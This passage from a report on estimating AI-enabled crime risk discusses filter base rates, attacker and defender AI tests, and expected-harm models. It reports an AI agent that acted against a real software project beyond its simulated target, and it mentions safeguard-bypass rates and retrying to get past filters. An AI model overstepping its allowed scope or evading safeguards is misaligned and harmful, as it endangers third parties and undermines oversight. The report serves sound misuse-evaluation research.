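
A bank acts as a guardian when it checks payments leaving the firm's account, and as a place manager when it runs the account that receives the stolen money. The next table gives an invented timetable for the invoice fraud.

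| Time | What happens | Who could stop it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10:00 | The fraudster asks a model to write as the supplier | AI company (handler) | Refuses or closes the account |
| Monday, 14:00 | The fraudster sets up a web address like the supplier's | Web host (place manager) | Suspends the address |
| Tuesday, 9:00 | The invoice arrives | E-mail provider (place manager) | Quarantines the message |
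| Tuesday, 11:00 | The clerk enters the new bank details | A colleague (guardian) | Telephones the supplier |
| Tuesday, 15:00 | The clerk pays | The firm's bank (guardian) | Holds the payment |
| Wednesday, 9:00 | The fraudster moves the money on | The receiving bank (place manager) | Freezes the account |

The six guardians differ greatly in how likely they are to notice the fraud. The AI company sees a request for a polite business letter, which honest suppliers also need when they change banks. The colleague can phone the real supplier and settle the matter in two minutes. The firm could still lose the money if the colleague was on holiday and the invoice passed everyone else's automatic checks, so an evaluator who recorded only that all six guardians were present would overestimate the firm's safety.

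### Four measures of a guardian

Evaluators learn more by measuring how well each protector works:

- Share of misuse detected: how many of the fraudulent invoices the protector flags. Only a test can measure this properly, because elsewhere nobody can count the frauds that everybody missed.
- Time to detection: how long the protector takes to notice, compared with how long the offender needs to do the harm.
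- Share of alerts acted on: how many warnings lead somebody to do something.
- Wrongful blocks: how many honest requests, messages or payments the protector stops.

Suppose an evaluator sends 100 fraudulent invoices to a mock firm. The firm's software flags 80, and staff look at 60 of those alerts, 45 of them before the money leaves. The software's seller could truthfully advertise 80% detection, but the firm prevented only 45% of the frauds.

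In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), AI agents imitate known hacking groups on a practice network while another agent defends it. The paper measures the time between the attacker's first visible action and the first detection. An evaluator also needs to know when the harm occurred, because detection after 20 minutes leaves time to stop a theft that takes a day but not one that takes ten minutes.

### Why most alerts can be false alarms

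Wrongful blocks matter because misuse is rare. Suppose an AI company's filter catches 95% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of other requests, and that 1 request in 10,000 is misuse. Out of a million requests, the filter would give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other requests | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All requests | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

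Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts, or about 1%, are correct. If the company blocks everything the filter flags, it turns away about 10,000 legitimate requests to stop 95 bad ones. Checking each alert for five minutes would take employees about 840 hours.

Even a filter that caught all 100 cases of misuse would be right in only about 1% of its alerts if it still wrongly flagged 1% of honest requests. If that rate fell to 0.01%, a filter that caught 95 cases would be right in about half of its alerts, because it would wrongly flag only about 100 honest requests.

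The company could also send flagged requests to a slower second check. If that check kept the flag on 90% of the misuse and only 1% of the rest, about 86 bad requests and 100 honest ones would remain flagged. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first, and both might well flag a pharmacist's honest question about poisons.

A filter can look much better in a test than in use. Testers often want plenty of examples of misuse, so they might use equal numbers of bad and honest requests. On that mixture, 99% of the same filter's alerts would be correct. Evaluators should publish the detection rate and the wrongful-flag rate separately, so a company can work out the share of correct alerts for its own users.

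### Safeguards off, safeguards on and live defenders

Evaluators can test a model with its safeguards off, with them on, or against a network that somebody is defending. Each test supports a different conclusion.

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | What the model could do for somebody who got past its safeguards | How many people could get past them |
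| Safeguards on | How much help testers of a given skill get from the model as sold | What a more patient offender would get, or one with another model |
| Live defenders | How far these defenders reduce the attacker's success on this network | How many real targets have defenders as good |

Switching the safeguards off has risks. The software company Hexnode describes a 2026 test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disabled Claude Mythos 5's hacking filters and gave the model live internet access. During the test, an agent that was supposed to attack only a simulated network acted against a real software project.

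Testers leave the safeguards on and look for ways around them. AISI proposed principles for such tests in February 2025 and published an example safety case that relies on safeguards against misuse in May. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report a more recent comparison by Anthropic. Simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on.

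Anthropic was testing a competitor, so an independent repeat would be valuable. The result also does not show that nobody can get past Claude's safeguards. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that defeated the best-defended systems it knew of. Safeguard tests are most informative when the testers report the effort involved, such as their skill and the hours they spent, because a safeguard that takes an expert a month to defeat will stop most fraudsters.

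Many tests of hacking ability have no guardian. AISI built a simulated company network in which a full takeover requires 32 steps and, by its estimate, would take people 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. But the network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say for sure how it would do against well-defended ones.

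That uncertainty matters because companies' thresholds often refer to defended targets. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, lists a Meta threshold about breaking into a corporate network protected by "best practice", such as full security updates. One of OpenAI's refers to "reasonably hardened targets". A model that takes over an undefended network may or may not have reached these thresholds, though one that fails there probably hasn't. The forum says companies disagree on what counts as best practice, so two companies could test the same model against very different defences.

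### AI defenders on test networks

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison needed to test the role of guardians in routine activity theory. They had the same AI attacker, based on Claude Opus 4.6, attack the same networks with and without AI defenders. The attacker had an hour to collect "flags", hidden pieces of text that stand in for valuable data.

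| Defence | Flags taken on 6 machines | Flags taken on 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent defending one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent in control of every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

A lone defender made little difference. On the small network, it secured one web server within five minutes, but the attacker got in through a second server with the same flaw. On the large network, one of the defenders protected a database that the attacker never reached.

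The defending agents got perfect scores on the large network, but they blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. Customers and employees would have lost access as well. This makes the scores less impressive, because the firm could have got the same result by disconnecting its computers. The published comparison gives the flags taken, the time until the first one and the cost of the defence, but not how much ordinary work could continue, which a firm would also need to know.

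The comparison also includes a "defence success" rate, the share of flags that the attacker did not get. One defender scores 33% in a session where the attacker took 20 of 30 flags. The attacker also took 20 when nobody was defending, so the defender prevented nothing. Defence success should be measured against the 20 flags lost without a defender, so a defender that holds the attacker to 18 has prevented 2 of 20, or 10%.

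Fast detection isn't enough, as a harder test on an imitation company network of about 20 machines showed. With Claude Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker took over 45% fewer machines and progressed at a third of the speed. A smaller model detected the attacker ten times sooner than Opus did, but it failed to change the passwords and locked itself out. The attacker then took over 11 of 13 machines, the same as with no defender.

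These defenders had advantages that many real ones lack. On the harder network, they started 30 minutes before the attacker, with a map of the network and administrators' passwords. A real company should know its own network, but it seldom has advance warning of an attack.

Other tests suggest that AI defenders often fail to recognise evidence of an attack. Security Today (2026) reports on a vendor's study in which the best model found an average of 46% of the evidence for each type of attacker activity. It found 63% of the signs that an attacker was acquiring tools and accounts, but only 25% of the signs that one was gathering data to steal. The study suggests that defence is harder to automate than attack because an attacker can tell when it has succeeded, while a defender doesn't know how many signs there are to find. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that AI attackers could complete part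 of a realistic attack, but when the network had defences, they left warning signals that a competent guardian could have noticed.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect defended tests to remain difficult as AI improves, because the defenders will improve too. This makes results hard to compare from year to year. If next year's attacker captures fewer flags, the attacker may be worse or the defender may be better. Evaluators could avoid this problem by keeping one defender unchanged and testing the newest one separately.

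### Open-weight models and faster attacks

AI can weaken guardianship by removing the handler. The developer of an open-weight model never sees what users ask it for, and users can train away the model's safeguards, as somebody had done with the two uncensored models in the UK fraud study.

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In October 2026 AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had done this. The filtering was an effective safeguard, but it might not survive further training by a user.

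Open-weight models, which have no handler, are not far behind closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.3 came out after that comparison, and Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working attacks on software flaws in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations.

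By 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download, nobody had publicly linked it to a serious attack. Blanco credits this observation to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who considers it an argument against banning open models. The lack of known links is some evidence that the immediate danger was smaller than Anthropic feared. But victims can rarely tell which model an attacker used, and no company has logs of how a downloaded model is used, so such attacks could easily have happened without being publicly linked to GLM-5.3.

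A company that rents out computers might partly replace the missing handler by acting as a place manager. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That is far too many for an ordinary laptop, so most offenders would probably have to rent computers to run it. The rental company could close an account after complaints, but it would know much less than an AI company does about what its customer was asking the model to do.

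Faster attacks also give guardians less time. *BlueSTAR* (2026) describes a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which an AI system did 80% to 90% of the work against about 30 targets. People stepped in at only four to six points. Security teams have automated detection and many routine responses, but people still make most of the larger decisions, such as whether to disconnect a server. In the undefended 30-machine test above, the attacker took its first flag after 22 minutes, so an analyst who takes half an hour to reach an alert would have been too late to prevent it.

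Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), which draws on the security company's own cases, finds that AI helps both attackers and defenders do familiar things faster, with limited evidence of entirely new types of attack. If so, many existing checks should still work, as long as they are fast enough. A program that compares the account number on each invoice with the supplier's previous one would flag the false invoice however well a model had written it. AI could also check for less obvious signs, such as a payment that doesn't fit the firm's usual pattern.

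### Flaws found and flaws fixed

AI can also help guardians by finding software flaws before criminals do. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its strongest models so they can look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to the maintainers of open-source programs, who are often volunteers, and keeps a public ledger of these reports.

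The security company VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in November 2026. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the review's counts for 2 November.

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic's (2026) summary dashboard gives a higher figure for the same date, with 629 of 5,087 reported flaws patched, or 12%. The number of flaws Anthropic had reported is almost the same in both sources, so the difference is mainly in the number fixed. VulnCheck says Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, which may explain part of the difference.

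Even on Anthropic's figures, the backlog of reported but unpatched flaws grew. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, according to totals quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The share patched therefore doubled by November, from 6% to 12%, while the backlog rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

Some of VulnCheck's criticism is too harsh. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) contrasts nearly 12,000 new findings since September with only 15 new fixes. Most of those findings were candidates that nobody had yet checked or reported, so maintainers could not have fixed them. Cornelißen (2026) also points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only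 2 of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, so the slow repairs may have done little harm so far.

The delay comes mostly from the time people need to check and fix the flaws. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that people had reviewed about 6,000 of over 29,000 candidate flaws. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent most of its reports to maintainers without that check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, examined 34 such reports. According to Poireault, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor. False alarms take up volunteers' time, as they do for bank fraud teams.

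Repairs can be quick when the same organisation finds the flaw and controls the system. AISI used AI models to look for errors in the set-up of its own research platform, and its staff found and fixed several in two weeks.

A target remains as suitable as before until somebody fixes its flaw, and other people may find the same flaw in the meantime. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cites a growing rate of such rediscovery. From January 2027, the company will usually wait 30 days instead of 90 before publishing a serious flaw. The shorter deadline should get maintainers to fix flaws faster, but if they miss it, criminals can also learn about the unfixed flaw from the publication.

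A patch protects only the computers that have it installed. To find out whether AI has improved protection, an evaluator should measure the time from finding a flaw until most affected computers are patched, and compare it with the time an attacker needs to find and use the same flaw.

### Identity checks and restricted access

A developer can keep some control by choosing who may use its most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic also has a verification programme that loosens Claude's safeguards for approved security professionals. In October 2026, the company merged this programme with Project Glasswing into three levels of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

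Such checks address the base-rate problem. A request to break into a server looks the same whether it comes from a criminal or from a tester the server's owner hired. If the company already knows who the tester is, it can allow the request without allowing it for everybody.

Honest users bear most of the burden. Suppose 10,000 genuine security workers and 100 criminals apply to use a model with weaker safeguards than the public gets, and the check wrongly rejects 5% of the workers and admits 10% of the criminals. It keeps out 90 criminals but also turns away 500 workers who might have used the model to protect somebody. The other 10 criminals get access with the weaker safeguards.

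Other honest users may never apply. A volunteer who maintains a small program may have no employer to vouch for them, and some researchers will not want to hand over identity documents. A hospital under attack also can't wait three days for approval. Large security companies will find all this easier than small charities, which may need the help more.

Restricted access also loses much of its value once an open-weight model can do the same things. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that this has largely happened. At first, only selected security partners could use Z.ai's GLM-5.3 (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026), but Z.ai let everybody download it after two weeks of safety checks.

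Uren goes somewhat too far, because even a few months can be useful. Fasano and colleagues say the limited release of Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start, during which they found more than 10,000 flaws. GLM-5.3 was available to everyone within about five months of that release, when maintainers had still not patched most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. The same head start would have protected far more people if repairs had kept up with the discoveries.

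Evaluators can test an access scheme much as they test a filter. They could send it a mixture of genuine applicants and actors with false identities, then record how many of each it admits and how long the genuine ones wait. Giving rejected actors an open-weight model for the same task would show how much the restriction hinders an offender who can use another model.

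## Combining the three conditions into one estimate

Evaluators who have measured the offender, the target and the guardian separately still have to find out how they work together.

### Eight versions of one fraud

In the simplest test, each condition has two levels. In the invoice fraud, the fraudster works with or without an AI model, the firm does or doesn't name its suppliers online, and the clerk does or doesn't phone to confirm new bank details. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and the evaluator runs the fraud many times in each. Nobody appears to have published a misuse test with this design. The table shows invented results, in successful frauds per 100 attempts.

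| Firm names its suppliers online | Clerk telephones | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 40 | 80 |
| Yes | Yes | 4 | 8 |
| No | No | 10 | 20 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 2 |

Routine activity theory predicts roughly this pattern, with most crime occurring where a capable offender finds an exposed, unguarded target. AI adds 40 successes in the top row and only one in the bottom row. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one condition depends on the others.

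AI also doubles the success rate in every row, so a researcher who compared ratios would find no interaction. If the real results looked like this, separate scores would be enough. An evaluator could find that AI doubles success and that telephoning stops 90% of frauds, and then multiply the two effects.

But separate scores can't show whether multiplying them is safe. Suppose the clerk looks for clumsy English instead of telephoning. This stops 90% of the invoices that fraudsters write themselves but only 20% of the ones AI writes. Against firms that name their suppliers, successes rise from 4 without AI to 64 with it. An evaluator who had tested the model on unguarded firms and the clerk on invoices written without AI would have predicted only 8 successes with AI.

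Measuring an interaction, such as how much the telephone check changes the benefit of AI, takes about four times as many attempts as measuring AI's average benefit with the same precision. The extra attempts are practical when an AI agent attacks imitation firms, but a trial with human participants might need hundreds more volunteers. To recruit fewer people, an evaluator could run all eight combinations with agents and repeat only the most surprising ones with people.

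### A formula for expected harm

To get from success rates to expected harm, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* multiplies the frequency of attempts by the chance that one succeeds and the harm it does. Splitting these terms further gives the AI company and the target's defences a place of their own:

Expected harm = offenders × attempts by each × share the provider doesn't stop × success rate if undefended × share that gets past the target's defences × damage per success

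The provider is the handler, and the target's defences are its guardians. An evaluator can add another factor for a place manager. The target's suitability affects both the success rate and the damage, so the evaluator should calculate the estimate separately for each type of firm and add up the results.

In the next example, offenders make 10,000 attempts with each of two models. Model A is more capable, but its provider stops 90% of attempts. Model B is open-weight, so no provider checks what its users do.

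| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Attempts the provider doesn't stop | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Success rate if undefended | 40% | 25% |
| Successes if nobody defended the firms | 400 | 2,500 |
| Share that gets past the firms' defences | 50% | 50% |
| Successful frauds | 200 | 1,250 |

If each fraud costs the victim £2,000, model A causes losses of £400,000 and model B £2.5 million. A capability test would rank A as more dangerous, even though B causes more than six times the losses.

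The reversal depends on the safeguard working reasonably well. If A's provider stopped only 37.5% of attempts, the two models would do equal harm. The reversal also depends on offenders using both models equally often. Many fraudsters may prefer a polished website to a model they have to install on a rented computer, and if they made only 1,600 attempts with B, it would produce 200 frauds, the same number as A. An evaluator who has no evidence about how often offenders use each model should say so next to the result.

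### Blocked users who switch to another model

Without its safeguard, model A would have led to 2,000 successful frauds instead of 200, so the safeguard would prevent 1,800 if everyone it stops gave up. Some will instead turn to model B, and studies of ordinary crime suggest that such displacement is common but rarely complete.

Suppose offenders take half of the 9,000 blocked attempts to model B. Of these 4,500 attempts, 25% would succeed against an undefended firm and half of those get past the defences, which adds about 563 frauds. The safeguard then prevents about 1,237 frauds rather than 1,800.

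Even if offenders took every blocked attempt to model B, the safeguard would prevent 675 frauds, because B is less capable than A. This benefit disappears as open-weight models improve. If B were as capable as A and half of the blocked attempts moved to it, the safeguard would prevent only 900. A provider's safeguard can therefore lose much of its value when another developer releases a better model, even if the safeguard itself works as well as before.

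Offenders can also try the same provider again, so a safeguard that stops 90% of attempts may stop fewer than 90% of people. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting through, somebody who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of getting through at least once. Banning accounts makes retrying harder. A safeguard test should therefore measure how many people eventually get help as well as how many requests the provider refuses.

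### When the factors depend on one another

Multiplying averages gives the right answer only if the factors are independent, meaning that an attempt that does well on one is no more likely than others to do well on the next. They may not be independent, because a more skilled offender is better at both getting around the provider's safeguards and committing fraud.

The next table divides model A's 10,000 attempts between beginners and experts. The averages in the last column are the same as before.

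| | Beginners | Experts | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share the provider doesn't stop | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Success rate if undefended | 35% | 85% | 40% |
| Share that gets past the firms' defences | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Successful frauds | 79 | 234 | 313 |

The averages alone give 200 frauds, but the correct total is about 313, because the attempts that get past the provider come mostly from experts. The evaluator can avoid this mistake by calculating each group separately, or by using the success rate among only the attempts that the provider didn't stop, which is 62.5%, in the formula.

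Some dependence is harder to remove. A fraud that pays well attracts more fraudsters, so the number of attempts isn't fixed. Heavy losses may persuade firms to start telephoning their suppliers, which lowers the success rate. A provider's filter and a firm's filter may also miss the same frauds. The formula describes one period and will go wrong if used to forecast several years ahead.

### SaferAI's nine models of computer crime

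The research organisation SaferAI has come closest to applying such a formula to real crime. In December 2025 it published nine models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each model combines a type of attacker, target and method, and the nine range from amateurs sending phishing e-mails to leading states spying on one another. Yearly damage is again attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack.

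To estimate an attack's chance of success, SaferAI divides the attack into steps based on the ATT&CK catalogue and assumes that it fails if any step fails. Small improvements at each step can therefore add up. An attack with eight steps that each work 90% of the time succeeds 43% of the time. If AI raised each step's success rate to 95%, the attack would succeed 66% of the time.

The starting values, for attackers without useful AI, come from police and government figures, security companies and the press. SaferAI used two benchmarks to estimate how AI changes these values. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws for which companies had paid a reward. Estimators judged, for example, how likely an attacker would be to get into a network with help from an AI that could solve exercises up to a certain difficulty.

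Human experts answered these questions for only one scenario, in which a criminal gang holds a small company's files to ransom. SaferAI approached 43 specialists and nine took part. They estimated alone, discussed their estimates in an online workshop, and then estimated again. An expert could face 50 questions, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty, each requiring a best guess, a range and a reason. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary experts, and one human specialist looked for implausible values.

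With the best AI of late 2025, the estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. None of the four factors was the main cause across all of them. Amateur phishing had the largest proportional increase, but the evidence for that result is weak because neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive people, and a language model supplied the estimates.

The estimated damage fell for spying by leading states and for ransom attacks on large companies. SaferAI suspects that this is partly an artefact. The simulated experts' answers suggested that clumsy AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers, and their ranges were often narrower than those of the starting values. Narrower ranges can lower the average a lot when rare disasters make up much of it. If an attack costs £1 million nine times out of ten and £50 million the tenth time, the average is £5.9 million. An estimate that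 omits the rare case will show a large fall even if AI has changed nothing.

SaferAI compared the simulated experts with human experts on the small-company scenario. Their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average. But the simulated experts gave figures up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times as large. Agreement on the separate steps therefore did not guarantee agreement on the total. The human experts also made mistakes. One gave a value for an attacker with AI that was only a third of the value without it, apparently after overlooking the starting figure.

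In the harm formula, SaferAI assumes that the provider stops nobody, because it reasons that determined attackers can already get around most safeguards. It suggests adding a factor for access as safeguards improve. It also assumes that targets' defences are the same as before AI. The models are therefore much more detailed about offenders than about guardians. SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

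### The Berkeley proposal for phishing

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a probability for each state of each variable. An arrow means that the first variable affects the chances of the second. Jackson and colleagues sketch one for phishing. Its variables include how well the AI writes and how good the e-mail filter is, and its outcome is whether an employee opens the malicious message.

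SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks, but the Berkeley researchers want to include more kinds of evidence, such as red-team results, reports on what criminals are doing and studies of how employees behave. They also give defenders their own variables, including how quickly defenders adapt.

Such a network can account for skilled offenders if the evaluator adds a variable for skill, with arrows to getting past the provider and to succeeding at the fraud. The evaluator can also use the network to infer likely causes from a result. In the example with beginners and experts, experts make only 10% of the attempts, but if a fraud succeeds, there is a 75% chance that an expert committed it (234 out of 313).

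Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's opinion as if it were a small set of data. Suppose an expert thinks that 30% of employees would open a message, and the evaluator gives this opinion the weight of 20 observations, so it counts as 6 openings out of 20. A trial then finds that 54 of 100 people open the message. The combined estimate is 60 out of 120, or 50%. A more confident expert would get more weight, which is a weakness if confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

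The paper does not estimate how much harm AI-assisted phishing does. The researchers built small practice networks and found that enough information exists, but extracting and combining it takes a lot of work. They also found no standard way to turn a test result into a probability.

The number of probabilities also grows quickly. If a variable depends on four others with three possible states each, somebody has to supply probabilities for 81 combinations. Data will exist for few of those combinations, so a large network may contain more guesses than the simple formula. Jackson and colleagues expect researchers to begin with small or medium-sized networks that answer narrow questions.

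### GovAI's model of destructive worms

A worm is a malicious program that spreads between computers without the attacker having to break into each one. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates how much AI could increase the damage from worms that destroy or lock data. Halstead and Righetti work at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation.

The history of computer worms fits routine activity theory well. Around 2000, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected huge numbers of computers. Then Microsoft began to filter e-mail better and issue regular security updates. After it made updates the default for Windows XP in 2004, the share of users with an up-to-date system rose from 5% to 90%. Major worms became rare, most likely because targets were harder to infect rather than because hackers had lost interest.

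In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. Within two months, attackers had used them in the WannaCry and NotPetya worms. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. They conclude that the main obstacle had been making "elite exploits", attacks that take control of widely used software without the victim clicking on anything. The leak removed that obstacle, and AI might also remove it.

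Their model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, it multiplies the chance that its members could release such a worm by the chance that at least one of them would want to. The classes then combine into the chance of at least one attack in a year:

P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Here p₁ is the chance of an attack from the first class, and so on. If two classes had chances of 10% and 20% and the others zero, the result would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%. Adding the two would give 30%, because it double-counts the years in which both classes attack. A 28% chance of a worm that does $10 billion of damage means an expected loss of $2.8 billion.

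Halstead and Righetti compare AI as it was in 2025 with a hypothetical case in which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to make an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. They asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) to estimate the chances, but supplied the damage figures themselves. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered in the summer of 2025, and thirteen superforecasters and four experts answered in a second round that winter.

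In the hypothetical case, the expected damage from the first major worm attack rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The model covers only the first attack because that attack might lead to copycats or to better security, and nobody knows which effect would be larger. Respondents disagreed most about whether states would release such worms and about how capable the mid-level groups are.

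The calculation assumes an open-weight model without safeguards and no benefit to defenders from AI. The survey also asked what would change if a company kept the model on its own servers with safeguards, or gave selected defenders four months' access before releasing it to everyone. The median respondent expected each policy to reduce the risk, but individual answers varied widely. Some respondents thought safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers.

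The hypothetical case is closer to reality now than it was during the survey. The median respondents expected AI to reach that level around 2030, and Halstead and Righetti consider those forecasts conservative since Claude Mythos appeared. They could not rule out that a model of that level, with open weights and no safeguards, would already meet their definition. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, has since come close to Mythos Preview in building attacks on software flaws. An uplift trial that gave moderately skilled people a model like GLM-5.3 would measure what the calculation's most important assumption now estimates.

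The three approaches treat the conditions for a crime quite differently:

| | SaferAI's models | Berkeley's network | GovAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offender | Number, attempts and success at each step | Profile of the attacker | Ability and willingness of five classes |
| Provider's safeguards | None | Possible variables | None at first, then a survey question |
| Target | Types of organisation | Employees who receive e-mail | Computers with widely used software |
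| Target's defences | As before AI | Filters and speed of adaptation | No benefit from AI at first, then a survey question about early access |

### Asking experts for the total

If experts have to supply most of the factors, it may be better to ask them for the total. A long multiplication can look thorough but leave out something important, such as firms tightening their controls or profitable frauds attracting imitators. An expert who estimates next year's losses directly can allow for these effects.

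Halstead and Righetti take this objection seriously. They cite research in which simple forecasting models did at least as well as complicated ones, especially when data was scarce. Each additional factor is another chance for errors to be related, and another choice by the researcher that readers will find hard to check. But they also cite evidence that breaking a question into parts sometimes improves the answer, because the parts are easier to think about.

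They therefore used both methods. When asked directly, the median respondents thought that the hypothetical AI would roughly triple the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. They expected total yearly damage from such worms to rise two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The model and the direct answers broadly agree on the order of magnitude, although the model stops at the first attack and so doesn't measure quite the same thing.

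This agreement is only modestly reassuring, because largely the same people answered both kinds of question after reading the same 16-page briefing. If the briefing misled them, it probably affected both sets of answers. Nobody can yet say which method is more accurate for AI misuse, because the hypothetical case never occurred under the survey's conditions, so there was no outcome to score the answers against.

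The stronger reason to estimate each factor separately is that it helps people decide what to do. If an expert says only that AI-assisted invoice fraud will cost £50 million next year, an AI company can't tell whether to improve its filter, and a bank can't tell whether to delay payments. If the expert also says that the filter stops 90% of attempts, the company can test that figure and correct it if it's wrong.

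Evaluators should ask experts to estimate both the individual factors and the total, and should ask for the total before showing anyone the product of the factors. A large gap between the estimated total and the product is worth investigating. The experts may have thought of a reaction by defenders that the formula lacks, or they may have overlooked how unlikely it is that six things all go right for the offender. Experts may also agree on every factor but disagree on the total, which means they disagree about how the factors combine. Averaging their answers would hide this disagreement.

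### How errors compound

Suppose the true value of each of the six factors in the harm formula could be twice its estimate or half of it. If all six estimates are half the true values, the true harm is 2^6 = 64 times the estimated harm. That is unlikely if the errors are unrelated, because some will cancel out. The exponent then grows with the square root of the number of factors, so the true harm could differ from the estimate by a factor of about 2^√6, or 5.5, in either direction. For model A, an estimate of £400,000 would mean a range from about £73,000 to £2.2 million.

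Errors are often related, however. An expert who is too pessimistic about one factor will probably be too pessimistic about the others. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* deals with this using Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picks an expert, draws a random value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The results show how widely the combined estimate could vary. Drawing all the factors from one expert at a time keeps a pessimist's answers together, but it can't correct a mistake that all the experts share.

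When a safeguard stops most attempts, a small error in its estimated effectiveness can greatly change the estimate of harm. Suppose model A's provider is estimated to stop 90% of attempts. If it actually stops 80%, twice as many get through and the harm is double the estimate. If it stops 95%, the harm is half the estimate. Evaluators should therefore report the share of attempts that get through, and test enough attempts to tell 5% from 10%.

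Comparisons between models are usually more reliable than estimates of total harm. In the example, model B does 6.25 times as much harm as model A. That ratio doesn't depend on how much a victim loses or how many frauds the firms' defences stop, as long as these are the same for both models, so an evaluator can tell which model is worse without knowing the average loss.

A rough total may also be enough for some decisions. Halstead and Righetti note that a Californian law on AI uses a threshold of $1 billion of economic harm, while OpenAI tracks abilities that could cause more than $100 billion. An estimate that could be five times too high or too low may still show which of these levels a risk is near, but it wouldn't help in choosing between two safeguards that differ by 10%.

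Any total should appear next to the estimates for the separate conditions, each with a range and a note on whether it comes from a test, crime records or somebody's judgement. Readers can then replace figures where they have better information. For example, a bank whose checks stop 80% of otherwise successful invoice frauds, rather than 50%, could work out that for every 10,000 attempts with each model, its customers would suffer 80 frauds from model A and 500 from model B.

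## Checking the results against recorded crime

Evaluators can check an estimate of harm against the crimes that follow. But they learn little from the comparison if the theory behind the estimate would fit any outcome.

### The charge of circularity

As Sutton objected, anyone can call the target suitable and the guardians incapable once a crime has succeeded. The subtitle of Steinmetz's *Routine Activities Theory* (2025) calls it a "kindly critique".

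One of Steinmetz's two main complaints is that the original theory is vague about which social changes matter, which daily routines lead to crime, and how. For example, a rise in Cohen and Felson's household ratio could mean that homes were empty more often or only that they had more televisions.

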